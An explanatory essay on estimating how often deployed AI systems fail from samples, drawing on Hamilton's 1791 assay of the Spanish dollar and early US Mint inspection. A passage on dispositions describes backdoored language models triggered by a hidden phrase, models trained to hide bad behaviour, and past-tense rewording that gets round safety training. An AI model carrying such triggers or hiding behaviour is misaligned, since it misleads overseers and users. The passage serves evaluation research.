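# Estimating how deployed AI systems behave from samples, with Hamilton's assay of the Spanish dollar as the model

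## What a sample can and cannot say about a whole

Sampling means examining part of a collection to learn about all of it. People do it when examining everything would cost too much or destroy the thing examined. A treasury cannot assay every coin in the country, because an assay, the chemical test of how much pure metal a coin or bar holds, uses up metal. A laboratory that runs an AI chatbot cannot read every conversation, because there are too many and most are private. Both have to measure a few and infer the rest. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury Secretary, did so in 1791, when he used a few assays of Spanish dollars to help decide what silver content to propose for an American one. AI companies now use sampling to estimate how often a model deceives its users or falsely claims to have finished work.

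The chatbots run on language models, which are computer programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a conversation so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Deploying a model means releasing it for real use by the public or by a company's own staff. In a pre-release evaluation, the developer tests the model before deployment by giving it a set of prompts, collecting the replies, and having a grader (a person or another language model) label each reply as showing or not showing a given behaviour.

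The prompts in such tests are usually hard on purpose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's usual mix as synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts, and real prompts that developers picked because they were difficult or adversarial. Such a mix is useful for finding out whether a model can fail, but poor for estimating how often it will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

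### The whole, the part and the gap between them

The *population* is everything the analyst wants the estimate to describe, such as all the Spanish dollars circulating in the United States in 1791 or all conversations with a deployed model in a given month. Choosing it takes judgement. In *On the Establishment of a Mint*, Hamilton (1791) excluded the older, heavier Spanish dollar because it had long been out of circulation, and an average that included it would have described coins no longer in use.

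The *sampling frame* is the part of the population that the sampler can reach. A treasury can reach the coins that pass through its offices, but not the ones in a farmer's chest. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, could reach ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, traffic from other firms' software, and any conversation with a file attached. About 1.3 million conversations remained, and the estimates describe those best.

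*Prevalence* is the share of units in which a given behaviour or defect occurs, such as the share of dollars below a certain weight or the share of conversations in which a model invents a source. Prevalence depends on the unit counted, since one user with fifty bad conversations counts fifty times in a tally of conversations and once in a tally of users.

*Sampling error* is the chance difference between a sample's result and the population's, and it shrinks as the sample grows. An assayer who takes ten dollars from a chest may happen to pick light ones, and a laboratory that finds 12 failures in one random batch of conversations may find 9 in the next. *Sampling bias* is a systematic difference between sample and population, and a larger sample does not reduce it. If people spend their worn dollars and hoard the heavy ones, an assayer who samples shop tills will underestimate the silver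 in the average dollar. A laboratory that reads only the conversations its users complained about will overestimate how often the system fails.

*Measurement error* is the difference between an instrument's reading for a unit and the unit's true value. Hamilton had assays of dollars of the same weight and age that differed by as much as 24 grains (about 1.6 grams), and he blamed the apparatus and the assayers' lack of practice. When the instrument is a language model, small error rates badly distort counts of rare events. For example, a grader that wrongly flags one clean conversation in a thousand produces about ten false alarms in 10,000 conversations.

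*Drift* is change in the system, its setting or its use after the measurement. The Spanish mint lowered the silver content of its dollar, so an accurate assay of an old coin gave too high a figure for a new one. Similarly, an AI company may rewrite the standing instructions it places before every conversation, and the old measurement then applies to a version no longer in use.

### The arithmetic of chance

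Sampling error is the only one of these errors that a formula can size up from the sample itself. Suppose a laboratory draws 10,000 conversations at random and finds 12 failures. The estimated prevalence, p, is 0.12%. If each conversation is an independent yes-or-no event, its variance is p(1 − p), the average of n such events has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error:

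SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers report a standard error with every evaluation score, and gives this formula for yes-or-no results. Here the standard error is √(0.0012 × 0.9988 / 10,000), or about 0.035 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.05% to 0.19%.

That interval is slightly wrong for rare failures. It is symmetrical, but the real uncertainty is lopsided because a rate cannot fall below zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the interval also shrinks to zero width when the sample contains no failures, which wrongly implies certainty. In their simulations with 100 questions per test, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation instead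 finds the lowest and highest true rates at which a count of 12 would still be plausible, which are roughly 0.06% and 0.21%. The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The precision of such an estimate depends far more on the number of failures than on the number of conversations. When failures are rare, the standard error as a fraction of the estimate is about one over the square root of the failure count, or 29% for 12 failures. To reduce it to 10%, the laboratory would need about 100 failures, which at this rate means reading some 83,000 conversations.

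All of this assumes that the conversations are independent, and often they are not. On a reading test, answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. When Miller accounted for this on one such test, the standard error was three times as large, as if the test had a ninth as many questions. Conversations from one heavy user, or dollars from a single bag, may resemble each other in the same way.

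Language models also have a source of chance that coins lack. A dollar has one silver content, which a perfect instrument would find every time, but a model's reply is one draw from many possible replies. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that a prompt that produced no failure in a few tries may still have some probability of producing one. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part from differences between prompts and a part from differences between replies to the same prompt. Repeating prompts reduces only the second part. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, taking two answers per question cuts the variance by a third. Repeats alone can never cut it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires new questions.

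### When the sample contains no failures

A laboratory that finds nothing has still learned something, and the *rule of three* puts a number on it. If the true failure rate is p, one random conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which so clean a sample would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

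Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. With no failures in 100,000 conversations, the laboratory can rule out only rates above about 0.003%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without a single death or complication. They reminded their colleagues that a clean record over a finite number of patients does not mean the complication will never happen. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, start from the failure rate instead and use the same arithmetic to calculate that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in 100,000 conversations.

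The factor of three depends on the choice of interval. Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses the stricter two-sided interval, which replaces the 5% in the derivation above with 2.5% and raises the bound to about 3.7/n. For a thousand cases with no failures, the upper bound is then 0.37% instead of 0.3%. Either bound applies only to the sampling frame and to failures that the grader can recognise. If the grader misses half of all failures, finding none in 100,000 conversations rules out only rates above 0.006%, rather than 0.003%.

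Whether an upper bound of 0.003% is reassuring depends on the volume of use. A service that handles ten million conversations a day could have a true rate just under that bound and still produce nearly 300 failures daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that harmful outputs from a supposedly safe model are in many cases rare but would still occur at the scale of a real deployment. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing even one example, so ordinary sampling is the wrong method for failures that rare.

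### More data, same bias

Suppose half of a model's conversations are ordinary chats, with a failure rate of 0.10%, and the other half are coding sessions, with a failure rate of 0.50%. The true overall rate is 0.30%, but the laboratory can sample only the chats.

| Chats sampled | Standard error (points) | Typical 95% interval | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.04% to 0.16% | 0.202 |
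| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.08% to 0.12% | 0.200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.094% to 0.106% | 0.200 |

Collecting a hundred times more data makes the interval ten times narrower but barely reduces the total error, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of bias and chance error. Nearly all of the error was bias, and more data collected the same way does not reduce bias.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three surveys with the official count of first COVID-19 vaccinations among American adults. The largest survey recruited active Facebook users and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, with margins of error too small to see on a chart. A survey of about 1,000 people, recruited by postal address and given tablets if they lacked internet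 access, was off by 4.2 points at that date, and the official figure had fallen within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. The official count has errors too, but the paper allows for errors of 5% and 10% in it, and errors of that size would not explain a 17-point gap.

They split the error of a survey into three factors that multiply exactly:

error = ρ × √( (N − n) / n ) × σ

Here N is the population, n the sample, σ the spread of the answers in the population, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer got into the data. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero. With about 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses, the middle factor is about 32, and σ is about 0.5 for a question that splits people fairly evenly. A correlation of roughly 0.01 is then enough to produce an error of 17 points, and nobody would notice a correlation that weak by looking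 at the data. By this measure, the Facebook survey in April 2021 was no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten people.

AI developers seldom have anything like the official vaccination count to check their samples against. If users who opt out of data sharing behave differently from those who opt in, a developer cannot learn this from its sample.

### Rates and dispositions

People who ask whether a model is really safe may mean how often it misbehaves in the conversations it actually has. Or they may be asking about a disposition, which is what the model would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

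A model's failure rate is defined only for a given distribution of conversations, unlike a dollar's silver content, which is the same whoever spends it. The rate is the sum of q(x) × f(x) over all kinds of conversation, where q(x) is the share of conversations of kind x and f(x) is the chance that the model fails in a conversation of that kind. The model determines f, and its users determine q. If 1% of conversations concern medication, and the model fails in 5% of those and 0.01% of the rest, its overall failure rate is about 0.06%. If the share of medication conversations rises to 4%, the rate rises to about 0.21%, even though the model hasn't changed.

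Test scores are also relative to the questions they cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. It finds that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Even the second measure covers only questions like those in the benchmark, which may have little in common with what users ask.

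A model's disposition is a property of f, including the parts of f where q is zero or nearly so. Suppose someone has trained a model to write sound code except when a certain phrase appears in the request, a hidden defect that researchers call a backdoor. If no user types the phrase, the failure rate from the backdoor is zero, and a sample that finds zero is correct but does not reveal the defect. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues on these grounds that tests of a model's outputs cannot establish its dispositions. It cites experiments from 2024 in which backdoors survived safety training, most persistently in the largest models, and in which training against the bad behaviour could teach a model to hide it. Those experiments are good evidence that a model's dispositions can differ from its tested behaviour, but weak evidence of how often this happens in models that nobody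 has sabotaged.

Some researchers try to measure dispositions directly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adapts a method from psychological testing, in which a curve links the strength of a tendency to the chance of each response. One of its examples infers risk aversion from a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. Researchers can use such a curve to predict responses to new questions, provided those questions work like the ones already asked. That assumption may not hold for language models, since putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get round safety training.

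A company that wants to know how many customers will get bad medical advice next month needs the failure rate, which a good sample can estimate. That rate doesn't measure security risk, because an attacker chooses the inputs. Someone who knows the phrase that triggers a backdoor will type it every time, and the failure rate for that user may be close to 100%.

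## Hamilton's assay of the Spanish dollar, 1791 to 1792

In 1790 the United States had no national coinage. The states kept their accounts in pounds of differing value, and the most common coin was the Spanish dollar, a large silver coin worth eight reales that Spain's mints struck in Mexico, Peru and elsewhere. That April the House of Representatives asked Hamilton for a plan for a mint. He delivered it on 28 January 1791, and Congress passed the resulting Act on 2 April 1792. Mints weighed coins in grains. A grain is about 0.065 grams and 480 make a troy ounce, so a dollar of 416 grains weighed just under seven-eighths of a troy ounce.

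Hamilton thought it dangerous for the United States to rely on Spanish coins. Spain had lowered both the weight of its dollar and its fineness, the share of pure metal in it, and he estimated the total loss at five per cent. But Americans accepted new dollars in place of old ones with little attention to the difference, so a man who had lent a hundred old dollars might be repaid with a hundred new ones containing five per cent less silver. Hamilton complained that a country without its own coins left its citizens' property "to change with the changes in the regulations of a foreign sovereign".

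The five per cent seems to be the fall in silver from the oldest dollar Hamilton discussed, with 386.75 grains, to the newest, with about 368, which is 4.8%. The University of Notre Dame's *Spanish Silver* gives a similar figure, 4.4% over 250 years, but it starts from the standard that Charles I of Spain set in 1537, a coin of 423.9 grains at .9305 fine, or about 394 grains of silver. A fall of 4.4% from there ends near 377 grains, which Spanish law still prescribed in Hamilton's day, though the coins circulating in America held less.

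### Which dollar to measure

Hamilton wanted the new unit to match what Americans already meant by a dollar. Congress had resolved in 1786 that a dollar should contain 375.64 grains of silver, but nobody had carried out the resolution, so he had to infer the unit from practice. People accepted silver dollars by count, regardless of weight or fineness, while gold coins had a fixed price by weight. Throughout the states, 24.75 grains of pure gold was worth one dollar, however much silver the dollar of the day contained. Hamilton therefore considered gold the steadier guide and later used it to set the dollar's silver content.

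One candidate for the silver dollar was the old Seville piece, which weighed 420 grains and held 386.75 grains of silver. Merchants still used it to calculate exchange with Britain, and it suited the oldest contracts for land. Another was Spain's legal standard. Hamilton had it on good authority that in 1761 this was 261 parts of silver in 288, or 377 grains of silver in a coin of 416 grains. He was sure that Spain had lowered the standard since then but could not find out how far. PCGS's *Silver Dollars & Trade Dollars of the United States*, an encyclopedia from a coin-grading company, explains that Spain had cut the silver without announcing it. Another suggestion was to take the mean of all known kinds of dollar, but Hamilton rejected it because most of the coins still in use were of the newest and poorest kinds.

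Hamilton chose the dollar in circulation, mainly because of contracts. Two people who agree on a price in dollars mean the dollars of that day, and most contracts still in force dated from after the coin had declined. Even people with older contracts had never objected to taking the current dollar at face value. Returning to the Seville piece would have made debtors hand over about 4% more silver per dollar than under the standard he eventually proposed.

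PCGS reports that some later scholars thought Hamilton should have used the Spanish mint's 1791 standard instead of the coins in circulation, but it finds equal problems with that view. The disagreement is about what the estimate should describe, so better assays could not have settled it. Spanish law would have been the right basis for a country that wanted to copy new Spanish coins, but Hamilton wanted to leave existing debts and prices undisturbed, so the coins people were using were the right population to sample.

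### Weights, assays and market prices

The dollar's weight was easy to measure. Several trials "in large masses" gave an average of 416 grains. This presumably meant weighing many coins together and dividing by their number, so that heavy and light coins largely cancelled out. If single coins varied by about 3 grains, the average of a thousand would have a standard error of only about 0.1 grain. But Hamilton did not record how many coins were weighed or where they came from, so we cannot tell whether they were typical.

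A scale cannot distinguish silver from copper, so measuring fineness required an assay. The usual method of the time was to melt a small piece of the coin with lead in a porous cup. The lead and copper turn to oxides and soak into the cup, leaving a bead of nearly pure silver. The weight of the bead divided by the weight of the original piece is the fineness. Some silver also soaks into the cup, and an assayer who misjudges the heat loses more of it.

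Hamilton used assays by several people, some working under him and some under Robert Morris, Superintendent of Finance in the early 1780s. PCGS's *History of the Early United States Mint* quotes Morris's diary for November 1781, when he asked a Mr. Dudley to assay Spanish dollars and French crowns, and Dudley did "a number" of them. Hamilton probably used Dudley's results, in which case part of his data was nine years old.

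The gap of 24 grains or more between these assays is about 6.5% of the silver in the coin, which is more than the decline Hamilton was complaining about. An unlucky choice of assay could therefore have hidden the decline or made it look twice as large. Hamilton attributed the gap to the assaying because he thought it was too wide to be explained by any likely difference between the coins.

Hamilton relied on the one experiment that appeared to have "the best pretensions to exactness", which gave 370.933 grains. Averaging all the results would have helped if the errors fell on both sides of the truth, but unskilled assayers who lose silver all err in the same direction, so the average keeps their error. Hamilton did not explain why he trusted that experiment. If he judged the assayer's method, the choice was sound, but if he picked the result that best fitted his other figures, its agreement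 with them proves little.

Hamilton's figure of 370.933 grains has more decimals than the precision of the assay justified. Assayers expressed fineness as the amount of silver in a troy pound, which is 12 ounces or 240 pennyweights. A reading of 10 ounces 14 pennyweights means 214 parts in 240, and that fraction of 416 grains is 370.933 grains to three decimals. One pennyweight more would have given 372.667. The assayer probably read the fineness to the nearest pennyweight or so, and the thousandths came from the multiplication.

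Hamilton also had evidence that did not depend on American assayers. Bullion dealers in Amsterdam and London bought Spanish dollars for their silver, so dividing the price of a dollar by the price of a grain of silver gives the number of grains the dealers believed the coin held. From such prices he calculated about 368 grains for the newest dollar and about 374 for the one before it, and he considered this a criterion that "cannot materially mislead". He had reason to trust it, since a dealer who misjudged the silver lost money, and market prices drew on far more coins than Hamilton could assay. But the prices were for dollars that merchants shipped to Europe, and a dealer's margin would make the silver content look slightly lower than it was.

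The mean of the two market figures is 371 grains, less than a tenth of a grain from the best assay. Both methods were coarse, so the close match is partly luck.

| Definition or measurement | Pure silver (grains) | Compared with 371.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Old Seville piece | 386.75 | +4.2% |
| Spanish standard of 1761, in a 416-grain coin | 377 | +1.5% |
| Resolution of Congress, 1786 | 375.64 | +1.2% |
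| Dollar before the newest, from market prices | 374 | +0.7% |
| Assay that Hamilton trusted most | 370.933 | −0.1% |
| Newest dollar, from market prices | 368 | −0.9% |

### How Hamilton reached 371.25

Hamilton could say only, from the evidence so far, that a dollar corresponded to 24.75 grains of gold and to between 368 and 374 grains of silver. He needed a single figure for silver, and he derived it from the relative value of the two metals.

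Hamilton wanted both gold and silver to serve as money, so the law had to fix a rate between them. A wrong rate would drive one metal out. He gave the example of a country that values gold at 16 times its weight in silver and trades with another that values it at 15 times. Each country will pay the other in the metal it values less at home, and dealers will profit by swapping the two metals, until most of the gold is in the first country and most of the silver is in the second.

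To find the rate already in force in America, he divided the silver in a dollar by the gold that corresponded to it. The 374-grain dollar gives 374 / 24.75, or 15.11, and the 368-grain dollar gives 14.87. The middle is very nearly 15. He then compared this with Europe. In Holland in December 1789 gold was worth 14.88 times its weight in silver, and in London the figure was slightly nearer 15. The American rate and the European one almost coincided, so he could keep the first without straying far from the second, and he called this fortunate. The dollar's silver then follows in one line:

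24.75 grains of gold × 15 = 371.25 grains of silver

This route to the answer is partly circular, because the American ratio came from the 368 and the 374. Their mean of 371, divided by 24.75, is 14.99. Hamilton rounded that to 15, and multiplying back by 24.75 gave 371.25. The independent support comes from the European markets, and it is less exact than 371.25 suggests. The Dutch ratio of 14.88 would have given a dollar of 368.3 grains, and the ratio of 15.2 in Britain's coinage law would have given 376.2.

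The mean of two issues is also the mean of the coins in circulation only if both issues were equally common, but Hamilton wrote that the newest kinds predominated. If two-thirds of the dollars in use had been of the newest issue, the average would have been 370 grains, a difference of only a third of one per cent. Hamilton had no count of how many dollars of each issue were in use.

### The Act of 1792 and the popular story

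Hamilton proposed a dollar weighing 405 grains, of which eleven-twelfths, or 371.25 grains, would be silver. A Senate committee chaired by Robert Morris, who had ordered the assays of 1781, then drafted the bill. According to PCGS, the committee agreed with Hamilton on the amount of silver but raised the total weight to 416 grains, presumably so that the American coin would match the Spanish one in size and weight.

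The U.S. Congress adopted both numbers in *An Act establishing a Mint, and regulating the Coins of the United States*. It gave the dollar the value of a Spanish milled dollar "as the same is now current", which wrote Hamilton's choice of population into law. It also kept his ratio of 15 and his gold content, 247.5 grains for a ten-dollar piece. The extra 11 grains in the silver dollar were copper, which made the legal fineness an awkward 1,485 parts in 1,664, or .8924. The Mint soon departed from that fineness in practice. The Act also required officials to assay a few of the new coins every year.

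Hamilton gave no sample size or method of selection for the assays, so nobody can call the coins a random sample. He attributed their lightness to changes at the Spanish mint and did not mention wear. He did not average the assays, and their disagreement was his chief difficulty. The usual popular account instead says that Hamilton had the Treasury test a random selection of worn Spanish dollars, and that the average result became the American dollar. Some versions also date the tests to 1792, the year of the Act, although the assays came before the report of January 1791, some of them perhaps a decade before the Act.

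The story probably began with facts. The 416 grains in the Act match an average from weighing many coins, and Hamilton did discuss the mean value of different kinds of dollar before settling on the current ones. PCGS writes that he used the amount of silver in "the average coin", and its entry on the 1794 dollar explains both the total weight and the silver content as an attempt to match the average. Both are fair summaries. But a reader who knows there were also assays can easily conclude that Hamilton averaged those, and people retelling the story can then replace "average" with "random selection".

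### Later measurements of the same coins

The first check came within a year of the Act. In November 1792 the House asked for assays of French, English, Spanish and Portuguese coins, and Thomas Jefferson, the Secretary of State, forwarded the results on 8 January 1793. David Ott made the assays at the new Mint, and its director, the astronomer David Rittenhouse, supervised them. A Spanish dollar of 1782 had 10 ounces 14 pennyweights 23 grains of silver per troy pound, or .8957 fine. One of 1790 had 10 ounces 14 pennyweights, or .8917. If each coin weighed 416 grains, the first held 372.6 grains of silver and the second 370.9.

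The second reading exactly matches the fineness behind the assay Hamilton preferred. That match should not be given much weight, because Rittenhouse admitted that he had discovered "a very small source of error" too late to correct it, and he did not give its direction. The difference between the two dollars is more informative. It was 1.7 grains, even though the coins were eight years apart in age, while Hamilton's assays differed by 24 grains or more. Hamilton was evidently right to blame most of the variation on the assayers.

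Many later writers concluded that bad assays had misled Hamilton, because the American dollar's fineness of .8924 was below the Spanish legal standard. The numismatic researchers Sholley and Salyards (2024) reply in *Alexander Hamilton and Silver Fineness* that these critics used the wrong coins or the wrong figures. Spain's law of 1772 did set the dollar at 417.8 grains and .9028 fine, or 377 grains of silver. But the law allowed a shortfall in both weight and fineness, and newly struck dollars from the Mexican mints typically weighed 416 grains and contained 374 grains of silver. In English, French and American assays of the period, the average dollar in circulation weighed 414.7 grains and was .898 fine, so it contained 372.4 grains of silver, about 0.3% more than the American dollar.

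On those figures, Hamilton's accuracy was partly good luck. His average weight was 0.3% too high and his best assay of fineness was about 0.7% too low, so multiplying the two partly cancelled the errors.

R. M. Patterson, a later director of the Mint, gave the same fineness for Spanish-American dollars in an official table of 1841, which lends the .898 some support. But it is higher than both of Rittenhouse's readings. This may be because some silver soaks into the cup in a fire assay, which would have made the early American results slightly low.

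Julian (2024), in *Notes on the Gold/Silver Ratio and Arbitrage*, accepted Hamilton's gold ratio but gave a different measurement of the coins. From the Mint's record of a deposit of Spanish dollars on 4 January 1803, he calculated an average weight of 415.72 grains and a fineness of .893. That makes 371.26 grains of silver, a hundredth of a grain from the American standard. He also reported seeing results that matched the 372.4 figure.

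Sholley and Salyards answered that the average weight in that deposit is a guess. The Mint recorded the total weight, 8,660.9 troy ounces or 4,157,232 grains, and Julian had to infer the number of coins. His average of 415.72 grains divides into the total almost evenly, but so do 412.995 and 410.55. At .893 fine, those weights would mean only 368.8 or 366.6 grains of silver per coin. Julian's figure is a little more likely because it implies 10,000 coins, while the other two imply 10,066 and 10,126, and a bank would more likely have counted out a round number, although that is only a presumption.

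Their other objection is that the coins deposited at the Mint would be a biased sample, with less silver than the average circulating dollar. Spanish dollars were legal tender, so people had no need to have a good one melted and recoined. Very worn ones were no longer acceptable in trade and were the most likely to end up at the Mint. This is a sensible explanation for the low weights, but it does less to explain the low fineness, because wear removes silver and copper together and leaves their proportion almost unchanged.

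The two sides also disagreed about the rules for deposits. Julian (2024), in *Further on Hamilton and the Gold/Silver Ratio*, cited a 1797 order in which Treasury Secretary Oliver Wolcott let the Bank of the United States advance foreign coins to the Mint, except Spanish dollars. The order referred to an Act of 1793 under which a Spanish dollar had to weigh at least 415 grains to be legal tender. In *More On The Spanish Dollar-U.S. Dollar Trade*, Sholley and Salyards concluded from this that any dollars the Bank did send must have weighed less than 415 grains. A dollar weighing 414.5 grains, at the fineness of .8924 to .8934 found in the Mint's assays, held about 370 grains of silver. Their conclusion depends on the Bank having strictly followed the order. According to Julian, the Bank relaxed its rule for a few months from November 1802, under a private agreement with the Mint's director.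 The deposit of January 1803 was made during those months. Sholley and Salyards had seen no document that recorded the agreement.

| Evidence | Weight (grains) | Fineness | Pure silver (grains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish law of 1772 | 417.8 | .9028 | 377.2 |
| New Mexican dollars, Sholley and Salyards | 416 | .899 | 374 |
| Average in circulation, Sholley and Salyards | 414.7 | .898 | 372.4 |
| Dollar of 1782, Rittenhouse | 416 (assumed) | .8957 | 372.6 |
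| Dollar of 1790, Rittenhouse | 416 (assumed) | .8917 | 370.9 |
| Deposit of January 1803, Julian | 415.72 | .893 | 371.26 |
| Deposited dollars, Sholley and Salyards | 414.5 (assumed) | .8924 to .8934 | about 370 |

None of these samples is random, and some of the weights are assumptions, but every estimate for a circulating or deposited dollar in the table is within 0.4% of 371.25 grains. Hamilton's assayers could not have detected the differences in dispute over the 1803 deposit. The lowest weights that Sholley and Salyards suggest for that deposit would widen the range to a little over 1%, but only for coins they think are unrepresentative.

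The dispute began with an old story about trade, which also offers a rougher test of the same number. Merchants supposedly shipped American dollars to the West Indies, swapped them one for one for heavier Spanish dollars, and had those recoined at a profit. If the Spanish dollars held 0.3% more silver, a merchant would have gained about three dollars' worth of silver on every thousand dollars, before paying for freight and insurance. Sholley and Salyards found only eight deposits of Spanish dollars at the Mint from 1794 to 1805, worth little more than $110,000 in all. Julian objects that the Bank held most of the Spanish dollars and was keeping them back, so the trade could have existed despite the few deposits. That is a fair point about the records, but the small margin still makes the story doubtful.

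Hamilton's ratio between the metals was also accurate for its time, though not for long. Sholley and Salyards calculate an average of 14.95 on the London and Hamburg exchanges for 1790 to 1792. Julian cites yearly figures from the nineteenth-century statistician Adolph Soetbeer, which are 15.05 for 1791 and 15.17 for 1792. By 1794, when the Mint struck its first silver dollars, the ratio had reached 15.37, and the gold corresponding to a dollar was worth about 380 grains of silver.

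## Checking the mint's own coins by sample

Hamilton's 371.25 grains of silver was a target for coins not yet made. Once the new Mint in Philadelphia began striking them, someone had to check whether they met it. Stephen Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, distinguishes between a goal, which is a value to aim at, such as the proper weight of a coin, and a limit, which is the furthest a product may fall from the goal before an inspector rejects it. Mints called this limit the remedy, because the master of the mint had to remedy anything outside it.

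### The test in the Act of 1792

Hamilton's report had described how the English tested their coins and had advised something similar. Congress agreed, and section 18 of the Mint Act set out the procedure. Whenever the Mint turned a mass of standard gold or silver into coins, its treasurer had to set aside at least three of them. On the last Monday of each July, the reserved coins were to be assayed in front of the Chief Justice, the Secretary and the Comptroller of the Treasury, the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, or any three of them. If the metal was below standard by no more than one part in 144, the Mint's officers were not held at fault. If the shortfall was greater, the inspectors had to report it to the President, and the officers responsible lost the right to hold their posts. The next section made fraudulent debasement punishable by death.

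One part in 144 is about 0.7%, or 2.6 grains of the silver in a dollar. Hamilton's assays had differed by 24 grains, so assayers no better than his would have rejected good coins and passed bad ones.

The rule of taking pieces from every mass was a good one, because a bad pot of melted metal could go unnoticed if nobody sampled it. Coins made from the same pot have nearly the same fineness, so an assayer learns little more from thirty of them than from three. The weakness was that the limit applied in only one direction, so a coin passed with any excess of silver.

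### The first dollars

The Mint's first silver dollars contained more silver than the published standard required. Its assayer, Albion Cox, found the legal fineness of .8924 hard to produce and thought coins of that alloy would darken in use. According to the magazine Financial History (2022), Cox proposed keeping the 371.25 grains of silver and reducing the copper to 41 grains, which would have made a lighter coin of about .900 fine. David Rittenhouse, the Mint's director, preferred to keep the weight at 416 grains and raise the silver to 374.75 grains. The Mint did this for more than a year without telling Congress or the President. All 1,758 dollars of 1794 and all 203,033 of 1795 were of the unlawful alloy. They held more silver than the average Spanish dollar in circulation, which Sholley and Salyards put at 372.4 grains.

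The people who brought silver to the Mint paid for this. Under the Act, a depositor received the same weight of pure silver back in coin, free of charge. Someone who brought 371,250 grains should have received 1,000 dollars, but at 374.75 grains each, the silver made only about 991. Each coin was legally worth one dollar whatever it contained, so the depositor lost about $9 in every $1,000 despite getting all the metal back.

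Financial History quotes Don Taxay, a historian of the Mint, who put the extra silver at 2½ grains per dollar, or about 1%. The Mint's figures give 3.5 grains, which is closer to 1%. John Vaughan, a large depositor, calculated that he had lost $2,260 and petitioned Congress, which finally repaid him in February 1800. To lose that much, he would have had to deposit roughly $240,000, more than the face value of all the dollars struck in those two years, so his claim presumably covered half dollars and smaller coins too.

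The yearly assay could not have stopped this. The excess of 0.9% was larger than the permitted shortfall of 0.7%, but the Act set no limit on excess. The inspectors also did not meet until 20 March 1797, after the Mint had issued the coins.

### The Assay Commission

The inspectors became known as the Assay Commission and met almost every year until 1980. In 1801 Congress replaced the cabinet officers with a judge and two officials based in Pennsylvania, who could get to the Mint more easily, and from 1837 the President could also appoint members of the public. In 1873 Congress set the sample at one in every 1,000 gold coins and one in every 2,000 silver coins.

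The commission sometimes found errors. In 1881 it discovered that the Carson City Mint had struck about 3,000 dollars at .892 fine, below the legal standard of .900 in force since 1837. If the Mint reserved one silver coin in 2,000 at random, there was a 78% chance that at least one of those 3,000 was in the box of reserved coins, and the commissioners still had to select it for assay. In 1885 they found a dollar that was 1.51 grains too light, when the tolerance was 1.50. In 1921 they found coins from Denver with too much silver, an error the commission would have ignored under earlier rules.

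By the 1970s the commissioners were testing copper and nickel coins. At the 1974 meeting they found a dollar 15 grains too light, consulted the rules and decided it was just acceptable. The numismatist Charles Logan complained in 1979 that members were unsure how to do the job and were reluctant to report a fault. If he was right, their long run of clean results was weak evidence that the coins were good. President Carter thought the Mint's routine internal checks served the same purpose. He stopped appointing members of the public in 1977 and signed the law abolishing the commission on 14 March 1980.

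### The Trial of the Pyx and the square root

The English test that Hamilton described was the Trial of the Pyx, named after the box that held the coins set aside for testing. R Documentation's *Trial of the Pyx*, the notes to a dataset from the trial of 1848, calls it one of the oldest continuous schemes of sampling inspection. It began by about 1150. The London Mint made coins from metal that the king, the barons and merchants supplied. The king was not powerful enough to declare what the coins were worth, so the parties agreed to test a sample against a reference bar of gold.

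In a description from 1280 that Stigler quotes, the master of the mint and an official called the changer turned the coins over on a table and mixed them thoroughly by hand. The changer then took handfuls from the middle of the heap, moving round it nine or ten times, until he had six pounds of coins. The inspectors weighed perhaps 100 coins at a time, so they made one weighing error instead of a hundred. They compared the total with the standard and allowed for the remedy. Unlike the American rule of 1792, the English rule applied to excess weight as well as shortfall, because merchants would pick out heavy coins and melt them at a profit.

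The inspectors made their mistake in setting the remedy for a batch. They took the allowance for one coin and multiplied it by the number of coins, n. But when coins vary independently, most of the variation cancels out. If the weight of a single coin has a standard deviation of σ, the total weight of n coins has a variance of nσ² and therefore a standard deviation of

σ × √n

The allowance should have grown with √n as well. Abraham de Moivre did not find this rule until 1731, according to Stigler, and he found it only for counts of yes-or-no events.

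Suppose a coin should weigh 100 grains, the standard deviation is 0.5 grain, and the remedy for one coin is 1 grain, or two standard deviations. About 95% of an honest master's coins then fall within the remedy.

| Coins weighed together | Standard deviation of the total (grains) | Remedy as the mint set it (grains) | Remedy at two standard deviations (grains) |
|---|---|---|---|
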